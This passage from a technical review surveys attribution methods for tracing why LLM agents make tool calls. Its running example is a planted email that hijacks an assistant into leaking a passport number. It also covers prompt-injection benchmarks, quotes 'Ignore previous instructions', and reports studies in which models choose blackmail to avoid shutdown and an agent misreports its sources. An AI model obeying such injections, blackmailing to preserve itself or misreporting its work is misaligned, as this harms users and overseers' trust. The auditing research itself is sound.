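- **Semantic Scope** uses the row of $W$ for a chosen token, so it measures influence on that token's logit.
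- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the whole probability distribution most. This is the leading eigenvector of $F = W^{\top}(\text{diag}(p) - pp^{\top})W$, where $p$ is the list of next-token probabilities.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of $y$ itself. It measures influence on the length of $y$, which scales all the logits and so controls how confident the prediction is.

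Fisher Scope can measure influence on the choice between starting a tool call and starting a summary. If almost all the probability lies on the two tokens that would begin them, $F$ reduces to $p_1p_2(w_1-w_2)(w_1-w_2)^{\top}$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are those tokens' rows of $W$. Its leading direction is then $w_1 - w_2$, so the score measures influence on the gap between the two logits. Temperature Scope would show only what made the assistant decisive, whichever option it chose. Both methods describe a single token, so analyzing a 40-token call would need 40 backward passes.

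Jacobian Scopes tests its scopes on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains story passages whose last word depends on distant clues, and IWSLT2017 contains German sentences with English translations. The test replaces the embeddings of the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and averages the fall in the log-probability of the correct last word. The older methods in the table are integrated gradients with a zero baseline and input × gradient, which multiplies each embedding by its gradient.

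| Model | LAMBADA: best older method | LAMBADA: best scope | Translation: best older method | Translation: best scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.72 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.55 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.34 | 1.20 |

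The best scope was always Fisher or Temperature. It beat the best older method by a statistically significant margin in 10 of the 12 settings. On translation, it lost for Gemma-3 4B, and there was no clear winner for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The winning margins were small (0.03 to 0.16), while removing random tokens lowered the log-probability by only 0.18 to 0.42. Any of these methods is therefore much better than chance, and the choice among them matters less. The comparison slightly favours the scopes because it picks the best of three scopes but the best of only two older methods, using the same results it compares.

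The scopes' single loss depended on how the researchers removed tokens. When they used padding tokens instead of zeros, the effect of removing integrated gradients' top-ranked tokens for Gemma-3 4B on translation fell from 1.34 to 0.42, and Temperature Scope came first with 0.48. A scope came first or tied for first in all 12 settings with padding tokens. The choice of baseline therefore affects the test as well as the attribution scores. Both versions of the test concern one word at the end of a short text, and the scopes have not been tested on tool calls.

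### HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, try to recover what plain gradients miss by combining three measurements for each token $i$:

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

The gate $M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that reaches the predicted position, traced through the layers and weighted by the size of the information passed on. $S_i$ measures curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. Curvature comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which is too large to compute, so the method estimates $S_i$ from the Hessian's products with random vectors. $I_i$ is the information gain, which is the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the next-token probabilities with and without the token masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$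 are both 0.5.

Pramanik and colleagues motivate the curvature term with the function $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ its gradient is zero, but raising $x_1$ to 2.1 increases the output. The second derivatives there are also zero, so the curvature term wouldn't detect the effect either, though it can help where the function curves smoothly.

On LongRA, a test of long-range word associations, HETA had a Soft-NC score of 10.3 with the model GPT-J, and the best of nine other methods had 2.05. Soft-NC measures how much the output changes when researchers disturb the input in proportion to a method's attribution scores. With only one of its three parts, HETA's average Soft-NC over several datasets fell from 9.78 to between 2.23 and 3.12.

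A clearer test of plain gradients replaced each token's internal contribution to the prediction with one from another run, then compared the resulting drops in log-probability with each method's rankings. For GPT-J, the rank correlation was 0.78 for HETA and 0.41 for token gradients. Of the ten tokens that gradients ranked highest, 35% had almost no effect, compared with 12% of HETA's top ten.

HETA's results on another measure are harder to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues joined an irrelevant story passage to a science passage containing the answer to a question. Their score is the share of attribution on the answer's evidence minus the share on the story. Shares add up to 1, so the score can't exceed 1, but the paper reports 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA and more than 2 for several other methods.

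HETA also loses the main advantage of gradients, because computing $I_i$ takes a separate forward pass for every token. According to the paper, HETA is slower than purely gradient-based methods and uses more memory. For 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens, the full method took 1,230 seconds. Splitting each text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and simplifying the Hessian reduced this to 580 seconds. On texts of 1,024 tokens, the same shortcuts reduced peak memory from 53 to 32 gigabytes.

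Even these figures look too low. Masking each token of a 512-token text one at a time should take GPT-J at least five seconds on the A100 GPU the researchers used, even with caching. The paper reports 455 seconds for 1,000 such texts, less than half a second each, and gives the same figure for texts twice as long.

The longest texts in the tests had 2,048 tokens, about a sixtieth of a 128,000-token context. Pramanik and colleagues note that splitting text into windows can miss interactions between distant tokens. This would matter if an attacker split an instruction between two emails that were far apart in the context.

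HETA's one experiment with tools passed a tool only the tokens that held the top 40% of the attribution. Accuracy rose by 4.1 points compared with passing the full text, while filtering with ContextCite's scores raised it by 1.4 points. This suggests that HETA can find useful text, but the experiment didn't examine why a model called a tool.

### Stand-ins for closed models and tests on recorded actions

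A backward pass requires the model's weights, not just token probabilities, so if an agent uses a closed model, the gradients have to come from a proxy model.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., 2026) tested this on 1,041 questions about actions that GPT-4.1 took in simulated customer service and in tasks with prompt injections. Each question concerns one aspect of an action, such as which policy allowed it or where an argument came from. GPT-5.6 proposed which step in the trajectory answers each question, and human reviewers checked its choice.

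Their method gives a small open model the history and a choice between the recorded action and an alternative without the aspect in question. It takes the gradient of the difference between the two options' logits, then raises the scores of tokens that resemble the question. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the labelled step, which is 1 if that step always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

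| Proxy model | ContextCite | Leave-one-out | Plain gradient, summed | Plain gradient, divided by √length | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The full method took 2 to 3 seconds per question, while ContextCite and leave-one-out took about 10 to 16. However, only the full method uses the question, so the plain gradients are a fairer comparison. When their token scores were summed, the plain gradients did worse than ContextCite with every proxy. When the scores were adjusted for length, they did better with two proxies and much worse with Qwen. The rule for combining token scores therefore mattered about as much as the choice between gradients and deletions.

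These results show that gradients can find relevant steps, but not that those steps caused GPT-4.1's actions. The researchers say they are trying to identify the visible basis of an action, which they distinguish from the causes inside the model. In a separate test on actions by the open model Qwen3.5-9B, gradients from Granite models matched the labels better than Qwen's own gradients did, although the Granite models were much less likely to choose the same actions. If the labels recorded what influenced Qwen, its own gradients should have had an advantage. The benchmark seems to measure how well a method finds text that a reader would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

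Success also depended on the kind of question. A system that combined the three proxies, with a small LLM to settle disagreements, ranked the labelled step first for 95% of questions about unsafe behaviour but only 37% of questions about where an argument came from. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the trajectory directly, scored 99% and 68%. In 73% of the system's errors about arguments, it chose a later mention of the value instead of its source. For the leaked passport number, it could blame a note in which the assistant repeated the number instead of the booking confirmation the number came from.

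## What lies between the context and the call: written reasoning and internal state

Repetition can hide the source of a decision as well as the source of an argument. Many agents write out their reasoning before they call a tool, so anything the reasoning repeats from the context appears there twice when the model makes the call.

### The email and the reasoning that repeats it

Take again the case where the assistant's reasoning says that the passport number must go out before the summary. Suppose this plan appears in 90% of runs with the stranger's email and in none without it. The table gives the probability that the assistant then chooses `send_email`.

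| | Reasoning contains the plan | Reasoning lacks the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Email present | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Email deleted | 0.95 | 0.01 |

In the recorded run, the email and the plan are both present. If an investigator deletes the email but keeps the reasoning, the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.95, so the email scores 0.03. If the model instead generates new reasoning each time, the probability averages 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.912 with the email and 0.01 without it, so the email scores 0.902.

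The score of 0.03 is the email's direct effect in this run, and 0.902 is its total effect. Investigators usually want to know the total effect.

Causal mediation analysis is meant to split the 0.902 effect into a part that passes through the reasoning and a part that bypasses it. If the email is deleted but the model gets reasoning from runs that had it, the probability of the call is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.856, so 0.846 of the effect passes through the reasoning and 0.056 bypasses it. But if the email stays and the reasoning comes from a run without it, the probability is 0.30, so 0.612 passes through the reasoning and 0.29 bypasses it. The split depends on which one changes first because the email and the plan are partly redundant, like the two emails that carry the same instruction.

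Another option is to treat the reasoning and the call as one fixed text and score its total log-probability. Suppose the reasoning also spells out the nine digits of the passport number. Deleting the booking confirmation then barely affects the call's log-probability, because the model can copy the digits from its own reasoning. But the model would have to guess the digits in the reasoning, so the combined log-probability still falls by about 20.7. However, the combined score covers everything the assistant wrote. If the reasoning starts with a remark about Tuesday's meeting, the score also credits the colleague's email for that remark, even though the email had nothing to do with the leak.

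Reasoning can carry the influence of a text without repeating it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They chose 40 questions on which a hint towards a wrong answer made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue 100 times from the first few sentences of this reasoning.

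The model gave the hinted answer more often as they supplied more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have nudged many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often comes before a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. So searching the assistant's reasoning for phrases from the stranger's email might turn up nothing, even if the email had shaped the reasoning throughout.

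A sentence that looks like the reason for an action can also have little effect on it. Macar and colleagues studied four reasoning models in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone by email to avoid being shut down. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model continue from that point, repeating this whenever the same idea came back. Declarations such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Deleting each sentence only once would have missed this difference, because the model often writes the same idea again a few lines later.

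### CAGE adds up the paths through the reasoning

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE, which follows influence back through the reasoning without re-running the model. The starting scores can come from any attribution method, which scores each generated sentence against everything before it, including earlier generated sentences. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, $A_{ij}$ is the direct influence of sentence $j$ on sentence $i$.

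To find the influence along a path, CAGE multiplies the numbers on its links, and then it adds up all the paths:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The first term covers direct influence, the second covers paths through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The sum is finite because text can influence only later text.

The next table applies this to the inbox example, using invented numbers. The reasoning is a single sentence, which accounts for 0.80 of the direct influence on the call.

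| Source | Influence on the reasoning | Direct influence on the call | Through the reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's email | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Booking confirmation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| User's request | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Methods that count only direct influence on the call would rank the booking confirmation first, while CAGE ranks the stranger's email first.

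Multiplying along paths assumes that a sentence passes on its influences in fixed proportions. Suppose one sentence of reasoning mentions both Tuesday's meeting and the plan to send the passport number. The call depends only on the plan, but CAGE also credits the colleague's email. Setting negative scores to zero hides any text that made the call less likely, such as a rule against sharing personal data, but Walker and Ewetz report that keeping the negative scores made the results substantially worse.

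The CAGE paper summarises its results as average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%, but that figure comes from a comparison with labels marking which sentences belong to the problem. Four Llama and Qwen models solved arithmetic word problems with the sentence "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real ones. The measure, attribution coverage, is the proportion of real sentences whose share of the attribution lies between half and one and a half times an equal share. It therefore rewards equal scores even when one sentence of a problem matters more than another. Across five starting methods, CAGE improved attribution coverage by 40% on average and 134% at most.

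The gains also depended heavily on the starting method. Coverage rose from 0.19 to 0.44 for Qwen 3 4B with sentence deletion, but stayed at 0.58 for Qwen 3 8B with integrated gradients.

Deletion tests gave smaller but more consistent gains. Walker and Ewetz replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the output's probability curve. A smaller area means the probability fell sooner. CAGE reduced this area in all 80 comparisons they discuss, by an average of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets. The largest reductions were 37% and 30%.

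### FlashTrace and DeltaTrace

CAGE needs a separate set of scores for every generated sentence, which is slow when a model writes thousands of tokens before it acts. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) first measured how much written reasoning interferes with tracing an answer back to the context. They had Qwen3-8B retrieve several facts from a long context, with and without written reasoning, and traced its answers with AttnLRP, a method that passes credit backwards through the model's layers. The reasoning received about 80% of the credit, and over 90% when it was long. Even with the reasoning tokens left out of the ranking, the share of relevant input tokens ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% without reasoning to below 10% with it.

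Their own method, FlashTrace, works in two passes. The first scores all earlier text for its contribution to the output. The second takes the reasoning tokens as the thing to explain, each weighted by its score from the first pass. The final score of an input token is

$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho\, w^{(1)}$$

where $w^{(0)}$ and $w^{(1)}$ are its scores from the two passes and $\rho$ is the share of credit that the reasoning received in the first. In the inbox example, this gives the stranger's email 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.61, the same as CAGE.

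FlashTrace adds up all the target tokens before it computes any scores, so its running time hardly depends on how many tokens it has to explain. On a machine with 400 gigabytes of GPU memory, it took less than 20 seconds for a target of 5,000 tokens, while the fastest older method took more than 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of over 130 times.

FlashTrace's accuracy varied by task. When the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, FlashTrace ranked 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, compared with 17% to 25% for the best older method on each version of the task. On questions that combine facts from several documents, the figures were 38% for FlashTrace and 34% for the best older method. When the model had to retrieve eight separate items, no method ranked more than 8% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth.

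Stopping after two passes leaves some influence untraced. If 80% of the influence on the call comes from a second sentence of reasoning, and 80% of the influence on that sentence comes from a first, then 64% of the call's influence is assigned to the first sentence and never traced back to the emails. Pan and colleagues found one extra pass sufficient in their tests. But *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that reason about images, describes a case where the evidence reached the answer through many weak paths. Following only the strongest path ranked the decisive patch of the image 51st out of 176, while adding up all the paths ranked it second.

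*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores the reasoning and the answer together as one fixed text, which avoids separate passes. The method runs the model once on the original prompt and once with every token under study replaced by an end-of-text token. It divides the difference in log-probability between the two runs among those tokens by working back through the layers. Because it uses the average slope between the runs, rather than the slope at a single point as an ordinary gradient does, the scores add up exactly to the difference. Scores can also be negative, so a rule against sharing personal data can count against the call.

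In a deletion test with Qwen3-8B on the examples Pan and colleagues released, DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks and worse on the three that ask for several items at once. The test replaced tokens and measured the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, which is very close to the quantity DeltaTrace divides up. The result is weaker evidence of how well the method would explain the call alone.

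### Tracing a claim back through earlier tool calls

An agent's trajectory has many rounds of reasoning, calls and results, and information can pass through several of them. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. The claim depends on the customer's health reason and on an insurance record the agent had looked up much earlier. Scoring the whole conversation in one pass gave the most credit to the latest tool result, which confirmed the cancellation and contained nothing about insurance.

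Their method, Tokengeist, finds the most influential earlier messages, then repeats the search for each of those until it reaches something the user or the system prompt supplied. If it reaches a tool result, it moves to the call that produced the result and traces where that call's arguments came from. ContextCite, attention weights or another method can supply the scores at each step.

They tested this on customer-service and other tool-using conversations with 3,970 labelled passages, such as an ID, a date or a restated tool result. In the main comparison, across four open models, one-pass scoring found 11% to 38% of the original sources, while Tokengeist found 82% to 94%. Following the link from tool results to calls without repeating the scoring produced almost none of this gain.

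GPT models produced the labels and people checked a sample, but Tang and colleagues note that nobody can know the true sources for certain. Finding where a value came from is also easier than finding why an agent acted. Tokengeist should be good at tracing the passport number to the booking confirmation, but these results don't show whether it would trace the decision to send it to the stranger's email.

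### Decisions made before the reasoning

CAGE, FlashTrace and Tokengeist pass credit through written text. But a model also computes a hidden state at every token, and later tokens can use these states directly. If the email had already determined the decision in those states before the model wrote its reasoning, the reasoning might only justify that decision.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for such early decisions in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They recorded the hidden state just before the first token of reasoning and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to predict whether the model would call a tool. On two sets of tool-use questions, the probe separated calls from other responses with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Its early predictions matched those from the end of the reasoning more than 80%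 of the time.

A probe shows only that the state contains the information, so they also altered the state. They took the average difference between states that led to a call and states that didn't, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's state as it read the prompt and wrote its response. At the strongest setting, this reversed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the questions and whether they added or subtracted the difference. A vector from an unrelated task reversed no decisions.

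The reasoning often supported the changed decision. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When the researchers added a vector to its internal state, it argued for setting the volume to 100 and did so. Attribution through the text would credit those arguments, although the vector caused the call.

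Whether a model needs a tool can also be predicted from its internal state at this stage. Sun, Liu and colleagues (*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, 2026) had six Qwen and Llama models try 15 kinds of task without tools, and labelled a tool as necessary where the model failed. They then trained a linear probe on the internal state before the first output token, using 900 tasks. On 2,250 other tasks, the probe predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

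However, the models didn't reliably act on this information. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have solved alone. Information can therefore be in the hidden state but have little influence on the call, just as an email can be in the context but have no influence on it.

Models don't always decide early, either. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, ran a similar probe at several points in the reasoning. Three-quarters of the way through, the probe still did little better than a classifier that saw only the text, with an AUROC of at most 0.68 against 0.63. By the end, the probe reached 0.98. The decision in that model apparently formed late, so it makes more sense to trace it back through the text.

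Deleting the stranger's email while keeping the reasoning also changes the hidden state at every later token, so it removes any decision the model had stored there. The small score of 0.03 therefore shows that the written plan is enough to produce the call, but not that the model relied on the plan in the original run, when it could also have used a decision stored in its hidden state.

### How one verb turns a tool call off

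Gong and colleagues traced the decision further by using activation patching on their pairs of coding prompts, where changing "write" to "discuss" switches Qwen3-8B from calling a tool to answering in text. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another and lets the model continue. Copying the layer 24 state at the last prompt token from a "write" run into the matching "discuss" run restored the call every time.

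They then averaged the difference between the two states over 300 pairs to get a vector. On 200 new pairs, adding it made the model call a tool on every "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" prompts. Rescaled for the new prompts, the same vector also switched `send_email` calls on and off in all 100 test pairs. In longer customer-service runs, with up to 15,690 tokens of context, subtracting it stopped 37% of calls, and adding it produced calls at 70% of the points where the model would have answered in text. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

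The prompt surrounding the request contributes more to the call than the verb "write" does. With a neutral request, the average probability of a call was already 0.85, and verbs like "discuss" reduced it to 0.004. The format template creates this tendency to call, and the tool descriptions make it sensitive to the wording of the request. Verbs like "discuss" activated features inside the model that make a call less likely. Switching off just five of these features restored calls on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts.

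Gong and colleagues found the same pattern in seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, although the vector transferred less well in some of them, especially Granite.

The verb's attribution score therefore depends heavily on the baseline. If the probability of a call with "write" is close to 1, replacing "write" with a neutral verb gives it a score of about 0.15, and replacing it with "discuss" gives it a score of nearly 1. Both scores are correct. The first shows that the call didn't need an explicit instruction to act, and the second shows that different wording from the user could have prevented the call.

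### Following a prompt injection through the layers

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested whether hidden states show if a text is an instruction to follow or data to read. They wrote 1,440 prompts in which the same command was either something to carry out or part of a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. A probe told the two roles apart with an AUROC of 0.92 in both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when they reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training. A classifier that saw only features such as length and punctuation did no better than chance.

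The role could be read at some layers where changing it did not affect the model's behaviour. In 100 pairs of requests, each with one for a weather tool and one for a calculator, Yu and colleagues copied only the part of the state that lay along the direction separating instructions from data. Up to layer 16 of Qwen-2.5-7B, this never changed which tool the model chose. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases, while copying the rest of the state instead changed it in 4% to 7%. But both requests in each pair were instructions, so the direction probably carries more than the difference between instructions and data.

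They also used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks with planted attacks. They paired a run in which the agent obeyed the attack with a run of the same task in which it resisted, then swapped the hidden states at layer 20, just before the agent's next action. Inserting states from the obedient runs into the resistant runs raised the attack's success rate to 65.4%, compared with 5.6% to 7.5% for three control changes. The reverse swap lowered the success rate in the obedient runs to 15.2%. These swaps show where in the model the decision can still change, but they copy the whole state, so they don't isolate the effect of the injected text from everything else that differed between the runs.

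### Internal causes as a test of attribution scores

Unlike human labels, these experiments provide cases in which researchers changed a cause inside the model and saw the call change. Gong and colleagues' prompts would suit a direct test of attribution methods. The prompts in each pair differ only in the verb, so a method that explains why the model called a tool *rather than* answering in text, using the other prompt as its baseline, should attribute the choice entirely to the verb. Plain leave-one-out would fail because it would score the format template at least as high as the verb.

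The hidden state at layer 24 allows a stricter check. If a researcher held that state fixed while changing the verb, most of the verb's effect should disappear, and its attribution score should fall too. If a gradient or graph method still gave the verb a high score, that score would reflect a route that no longer affected the call. A similar check could separate the two routes from the stranger's email to the call. The researcher would prevent the call's tokens from drawing on the email directly, but still let the reasoning draw on it. Any remaining influence would then have passed through the reasoning, and the researcher could see whether CAGE or FlashTrace attributed it to the reasoning.

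Neither Gong and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues appear to have compared their interventions with LIME, SHAP, leave-one-out or gradient scores for the context. The closest test is in the HETA paper, which compares attribution rankings with the effects of replacing tokens' internal contributions. However, that test used GPT-J to predict the next word of a text, with no tools and no written reasoning before the prediction.

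## Two tests on recorded agent runs

Two studies from 2026 compared attribution scores with labels on recorded agent runs. Qian and colleagues asked people to mark the sentences behind a few actions. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues) used an LLM to help label 1,351 trajectories. Both studies tried leave-one-out and a method designed for agents, which scores components in the order they appeared.

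### Revealing a trajectory one component at a time

Qian and colleagues introduce the problem with an imagined customer-service agent that issues a refund when a customer asks about a delayed parcel. Nothing in the log counts as an error, so a tool that looks for failures would report nothing. In this example, the cause is a stored memory that earlier refunds earned high ratings.

To find such a cause, their method reveals the trajectory to the model one component at a time. After each component $C_i$, it computes the log-probability of the recorded action $a$, and the component's score is the gain since the previous step:

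$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

In the refund example, the log-probability of the refund should jump when the memory appears.

This incremental scoring is the same as adding the two emails one at a time, in the order they appeared in the run. It therefore gives the first copy of a repeated instruction nearly all the credit. Qian and colleagues argue that the fixed order is justified because an agent's history is a sequence of events, unlike a flat set of retrieved documents.

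The order also reduces computation, because each context extends the previous one and the software can cache everything it has already processed. For the 128,000-token context with 1,000 components and a 40-token call, the model would process about 168,000 tokens, compared with 128 million for leave-one-out without caching.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the electrician's invoice. The assistant opens the invoice, which contains a nine-digit account number, and then calls `send_money`. The log-probabilities in this table are invented.

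| Context | Log-probability of the call |
|---|---|
| System prompt | −60 |
| System prompt and request | −24 |
| System prompt, request and invoice | −1 |
| System prompt and invoice, without the request | −6 |

Incremental scoring ranks the request first, with a score of 36 to the invoice's 23. Leave-one-out also gives the invoice 23, because without it the model has to guess the digits. But it gives the request only 5, because an assistant that has just opened an invoice will probably pay it even without being asked.

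Both methods give the invoice the same score, as they always do for the last component before the action, because removing that component from the full context leaves exactly the context that existed before it appeared. So any disagreement about which component ranks first comes from the scores of earlier components.

Incremental scoring also relies on some strange predictions. It measures how likely the model is to make the payment after seeing only the request, although a sensible assistant would open the invoice first. The gain from the request therefore depends both on how likely the model is to skip the invoice and on the information that the user wants to pay someone.

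### From components to sentences

Once incremental scoring has picked out the high-scoring components, Qian and colleagues score each sentence $s$ inside them. They add two quantities:

$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C)$$

Here $C$ is the trajectory up to and including the component that contains the sentence. Drop measures how necessary the sentence is and Hold how sufficient it is. The term $\log p(a \mid C)$ cancels when they are added, which leaves

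$$\text{Drop}(s) + \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

The score therefore compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence, and the full context plays no part in it.

With the rest of the context fixed, this formula gives emails A and B a score of zero both when either one is enough to trigger the call and when the call needs both. The ranking can still be useful, because an irrelevant email in the same inbox would score $\ln 0.05 - \ln 0.95$, or −2.94, in both cases, well below the two planted emails. With leave-one-out on log-probabilities, two redundant emails would score only 0.05 higher than the irrelevant one.

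In the actual method, Hold also removes the system prompt and tool descriptions, so the model sees only a single sentence. The probability of a long action given that sentence probably depends heavily on whether the sentence contains the names and numbers that the action repeats. Hold would then favour a sentence that supplies an argument for the tool call over an instruction that led the agent to act.

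Cutting off the trajectory after the chosen component helps with hijacked runs. If the assistant later repeats the stranger's instruction in its reasoning, the cut removes that repetition, so it can't mask the email's effect when the method scores the email. But the model then has to predict the final call without the steps that led to it, so the score measures neither the direct effect in the recorded run nor the total effect.

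### What the method found in eight runs

Qian and colleagues used the same model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to produce the trajectories and to score them. They report nine trajectories in the main text but list eight in the appendix. Of those eight, seven came from scenarios they wrote themselves and one came from GAIA, a benchmark of difficult questions for AI assistants.

In the case most like the inbox example, a prompt injection, the agent retrieves an email whose body contains the phrase "Ignore previous instructions", follows the instructions planted there, and leaks private information. Most of the other cases involve explaining advice or a final answer, so they are less direct evidence about tool calls.

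In one of these runs, an agent told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 ergonomic chair. The user had earlier ignored its advice to look for a cheaper laptop and reported that the expensive one had paid off. That report had the highest component score, and its highest-scoring sentence was about earning back $800 from video editing. The attribution suggests that the agent generalised from a single success.

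In another case, an agent can't find a report it needs for a training manual. It claims to have found "alternative sources" and writes the manual anyway. The user's request, which describes the report's findings in detail, has the highest attribution scores. This gives an investigator a reason to doubt the agent's account of where the content came from.

The GAIA case is harder to interpret. The agent had to identify an article's country and wrongly answered "Belarus". An early search result with "Belarusian" in its title ranked first, which makes sense. But sentences in which the agent said it hadn't yet identified the country also scored fairly high. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was aware of the ambiguity. A simpler explanation is that any sentence about looking for a country makes the agent more likely to output a country's name next.

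In two other cases, incremental scoring gave the highest score to the agent's restatement of the user's information instead of the original cause, the user's message. A delivery agent moved a parcel's drop-off point to the garage after the user reported a rainstorm, and the highest score went to the agent's memory update recording the rain. A fitness agent recommended gentle exercises because of the user's knee injury, and the highest score went to its earlier reply about the injury. In both cases the agent's wording was closer to the final action than the user's, so it raised the action's probability more.

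### Eighteen items and five annotators

Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers compared the methods against only the sentences that all five had chosen. Hit@1 is the share of items for which a method's top-ranked sentence was one of these. Hit@3 and Hit@5 are the shares for which at least one of the top three or top five sentences was.

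| Method | Hit@1 | Hit@3 | Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop plus Hold | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.833 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| ContextCite | 0.833 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Gradient | 0.700 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The scores in the top three rows correspond to 17 and 15 correct out of 18, so Drop plus Hold leads at Hit@1 by only two items. Even if the methods differed on only those two items, both differences would favor the same method by chance half the time. Leave-one-out and ContextCite have equal scores but may have chosen different sentences.

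The gradient method ran out of memory on long trajectories, so its row covers only the ones it completed. Its Hit@1 of 0.700 is consistent with 7 hits out of 10. The row isn't comparable with the others because the missing items came from the longest runs. It also doesn't show how gradients would do on long contexts, where they would save the most time.

The test is also easy in two ways. Every method received a component that the first stage had already selected, so it only had to choose among the sentences of a relevant message. Keeping only unanimous choices leaves the most obvious sentences, such as a line with the new safe combination when the user had asked for it. A method that only looked for words shared with the agent's output might do well, as text similarity did on TracLLM's planted instructions.

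Because these labels measure plausibility, a method that correctly found an unexpected influence would lose points. The high scores show that the methods usually pick sentences that people would also pick, at least in short, clear cases.

### The winner changes with the behaviour

Chen and colleagues tested whole components on far more runs. They counted a tool call and its result as one component. The runs came from AgentDojo and from two parts of the security benchmark Agent3Sigma. The Stage part has long conversations in which an attack can build up over several turns, and the Canary part gives agents real tools and files that persist between steps.

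Each trajectory ends in an action that serves the user's task, an unsafe action, or a refusal on safety grounds. It is labelled with one earlier component as the primary cause of that action or refusal. The table gives Hit@1 for the 1,349 scored trajectories.

| Behaviour | Trajectories | Leave-one-out | Incremental scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned action | 409 | 0.372 | 0.621 |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 0.541 | 0.341 |
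| Safety refusal | 409 | 0.697 | 0.154 |
| All | 1,349 | 0.537 | 0.369 |

Task-aligned actions were the easiest of the three kinds to attribute with incremental scoring but the hardest with leave-one-out, although Chen and colleagues write that they are consistently easier.

The overall figures depend on the mix of behaviours. If 95% of an agent's actions were task-aligned and the rest unsafe, the same results would give leave-one-out about 0.38 and incremental scoring about 0.61, which reverses the overall ranking. For an investigator who has already found a suspicious action, the row for unsafe actions is more useful than the overall figures.

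Always choosing the last component, a rule that needs no model, would have a Hit@1 of 0.379, because the labelled cause came immediately before the behaviour in 511 of the 1,349 trajectories. Leave-one-out beats this rule for every kind of behaviour. Incremental scoring beats it only for task-aligned actions and does slightly worse overall.

### Nearby and distant causes

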